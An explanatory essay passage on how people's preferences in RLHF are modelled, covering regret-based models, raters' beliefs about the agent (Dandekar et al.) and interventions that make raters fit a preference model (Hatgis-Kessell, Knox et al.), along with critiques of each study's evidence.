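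To test the two models, the researchers taught people the rewards of a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from the 50 who passed comprehension checks. The regret model gave people's choices an average probability of 57% (geometric mean), compared with 54% for summed rewards and 50% for guessing. The researchers then hid the rewards from the learner and trained agents on people's choices. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons only to help the summed-reward model. Without them, that model did worse than random driving.

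This is good evidence that people consider where a clip leads, and that accounting for this improves reward learning. But the gain in prediction is small, and calculating regret requires an estimate of the best possible future from every situation, which is much easier on a ten-by-ten grid than in a real city. The two models also agree when chance plays no part and both clips start from the same situation and finish the task. Regret would therefore change little in most chatbot comparisons, where two complete answers respond to the same prompt, and it wouldn't help a rater notice the wrong dose.

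### What people expect the agent to do next

In the regret model, people imagine the agent behaving perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that people instead imagine what this particular agent would do. Suppose a risky route leads to a fork where one branch is worth 10 and the other −10, and a safe route is worth 0. Someone who trusts the agent to pick the better branch will prefer the risky route. But if the agent picks the worse branch 60% of the time, the risky route is worth −2 on average, and training on that preference teaches the agent to take it anyway.

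They tested whether such beliefs affect preferences by showing people videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with one faster clip and one more cautious one. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would prefer more cautious driving about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis included only answers people gave with extremely high confidence. The crash may also have reminded people that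 driving is dangerous without changing what they believed about this car.

In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied both how often an agent acted at random near a cliff and how often a simulated rater expected it to. At three of the four noise levels, the average return was highest when the rater's expectation was correct. The largest loss occurred when the agent never acted at random but the rater expected 30% of its actions to be random, which lowered the average return from 7.9 to 1.7. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a rater who expected no random actions lowered the return only from −3.7 to −4.1.

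A reward learner could include these beliefs in its model, but it would then have to infer them. A preference for the slower car could mean that someone cares a lot about safety or that they don't trust the car, and their choices alone may not show which. It would be simpler to show raters how the current agent drives, as Dandekar and colleagues recommend.

### Changing the person's task

A developer can try to get people to answer the way the model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with versions of the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, they showed people each clip's summed reward or regret. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice with feedback. In a third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which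 path do you prefer?" and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target rule favors:

| Intervention | People per group | Target rule | Control group | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
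| | | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | 9 | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, people's answers matched regret more often than summed reward, which supports the regret model of people's default behavior. This higher starting point also left less room for the regret interventions to improve the match. People who learned to calculate regret and then switched to a new game found it harder to focus than those who had learned to add up rewards, so the training may have tired them out.

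Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but doing so requires knowing the reward function that the software is supposed to learn. The other interventions are practical, but the evidence for them is weaker. The significance tests treat hundreds of answers as independent, although they came from only nine or ten people in each group. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing checks, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining participants may not be comparable.

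Answers that fit the preference model better didn't always produce a better reward function. Training people to compare summed rewards made their answers fit the summed-reward model much better, but the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving less often than those from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to that model's identifiability problems. Training people to use regret did improve the learned rewards.

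The effects of wording were also hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider how much each clip had improved the van's prospects, including by luck. The wording had no significant effect on whether people considered this, but it made their answers fit the regret model significantly better.

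### Measuring values or shaping answers

One objection is that these interventions produce answers that fit the model without revealing what people value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions change only how people express their values. This is plausible in the delivery game, where everyone had learned the same rewards and the researchers could check the results against them. A shared rule can make answers easier to interpret, as a shared unit does for measurements.

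Any wording of the question also influences what people judge. Someone asked "Which path do you prefer?" has to guess whether to judge the van's luck, its decisions or its earnings so far, and people may guess differently. With a more precise question, the learner at least knows which of these people judged.

The rule may leave out something people care about. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to use summed rewards rated their agreement with that rule 4.2 on average, while those trained to use regret rated theirs 6.3, so the first group often gave answers they didn't fully endorse. If a company taught raters that the better chatbot answer is always the one with more facts, their answers might fit the model perfectly but provide no information about how much they value kindness or clarity. Raters might even adopt the rule as their own, as some people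 in choice-blindness experiments later favored faces they had never chosen.

Developers can't detect this problem from a better fit to the model, because raters who obey the rule fit the model whether or not the rule is good. To detect it, developers could ask raters how often they disagree with the rule, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, and let untrained people judge the final system's behavior.

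Changing the task can correct a mismatch in what people are judging, and an easier task might reduce careless errors. A new task could also expose some hidden differences, for instance by displaying the recommended dose beside each medical answer, but its designer has to know in advance that the dose matters. Asking raters which answer "reflects better decision-making" won't help if they never read the line that gives the dose.
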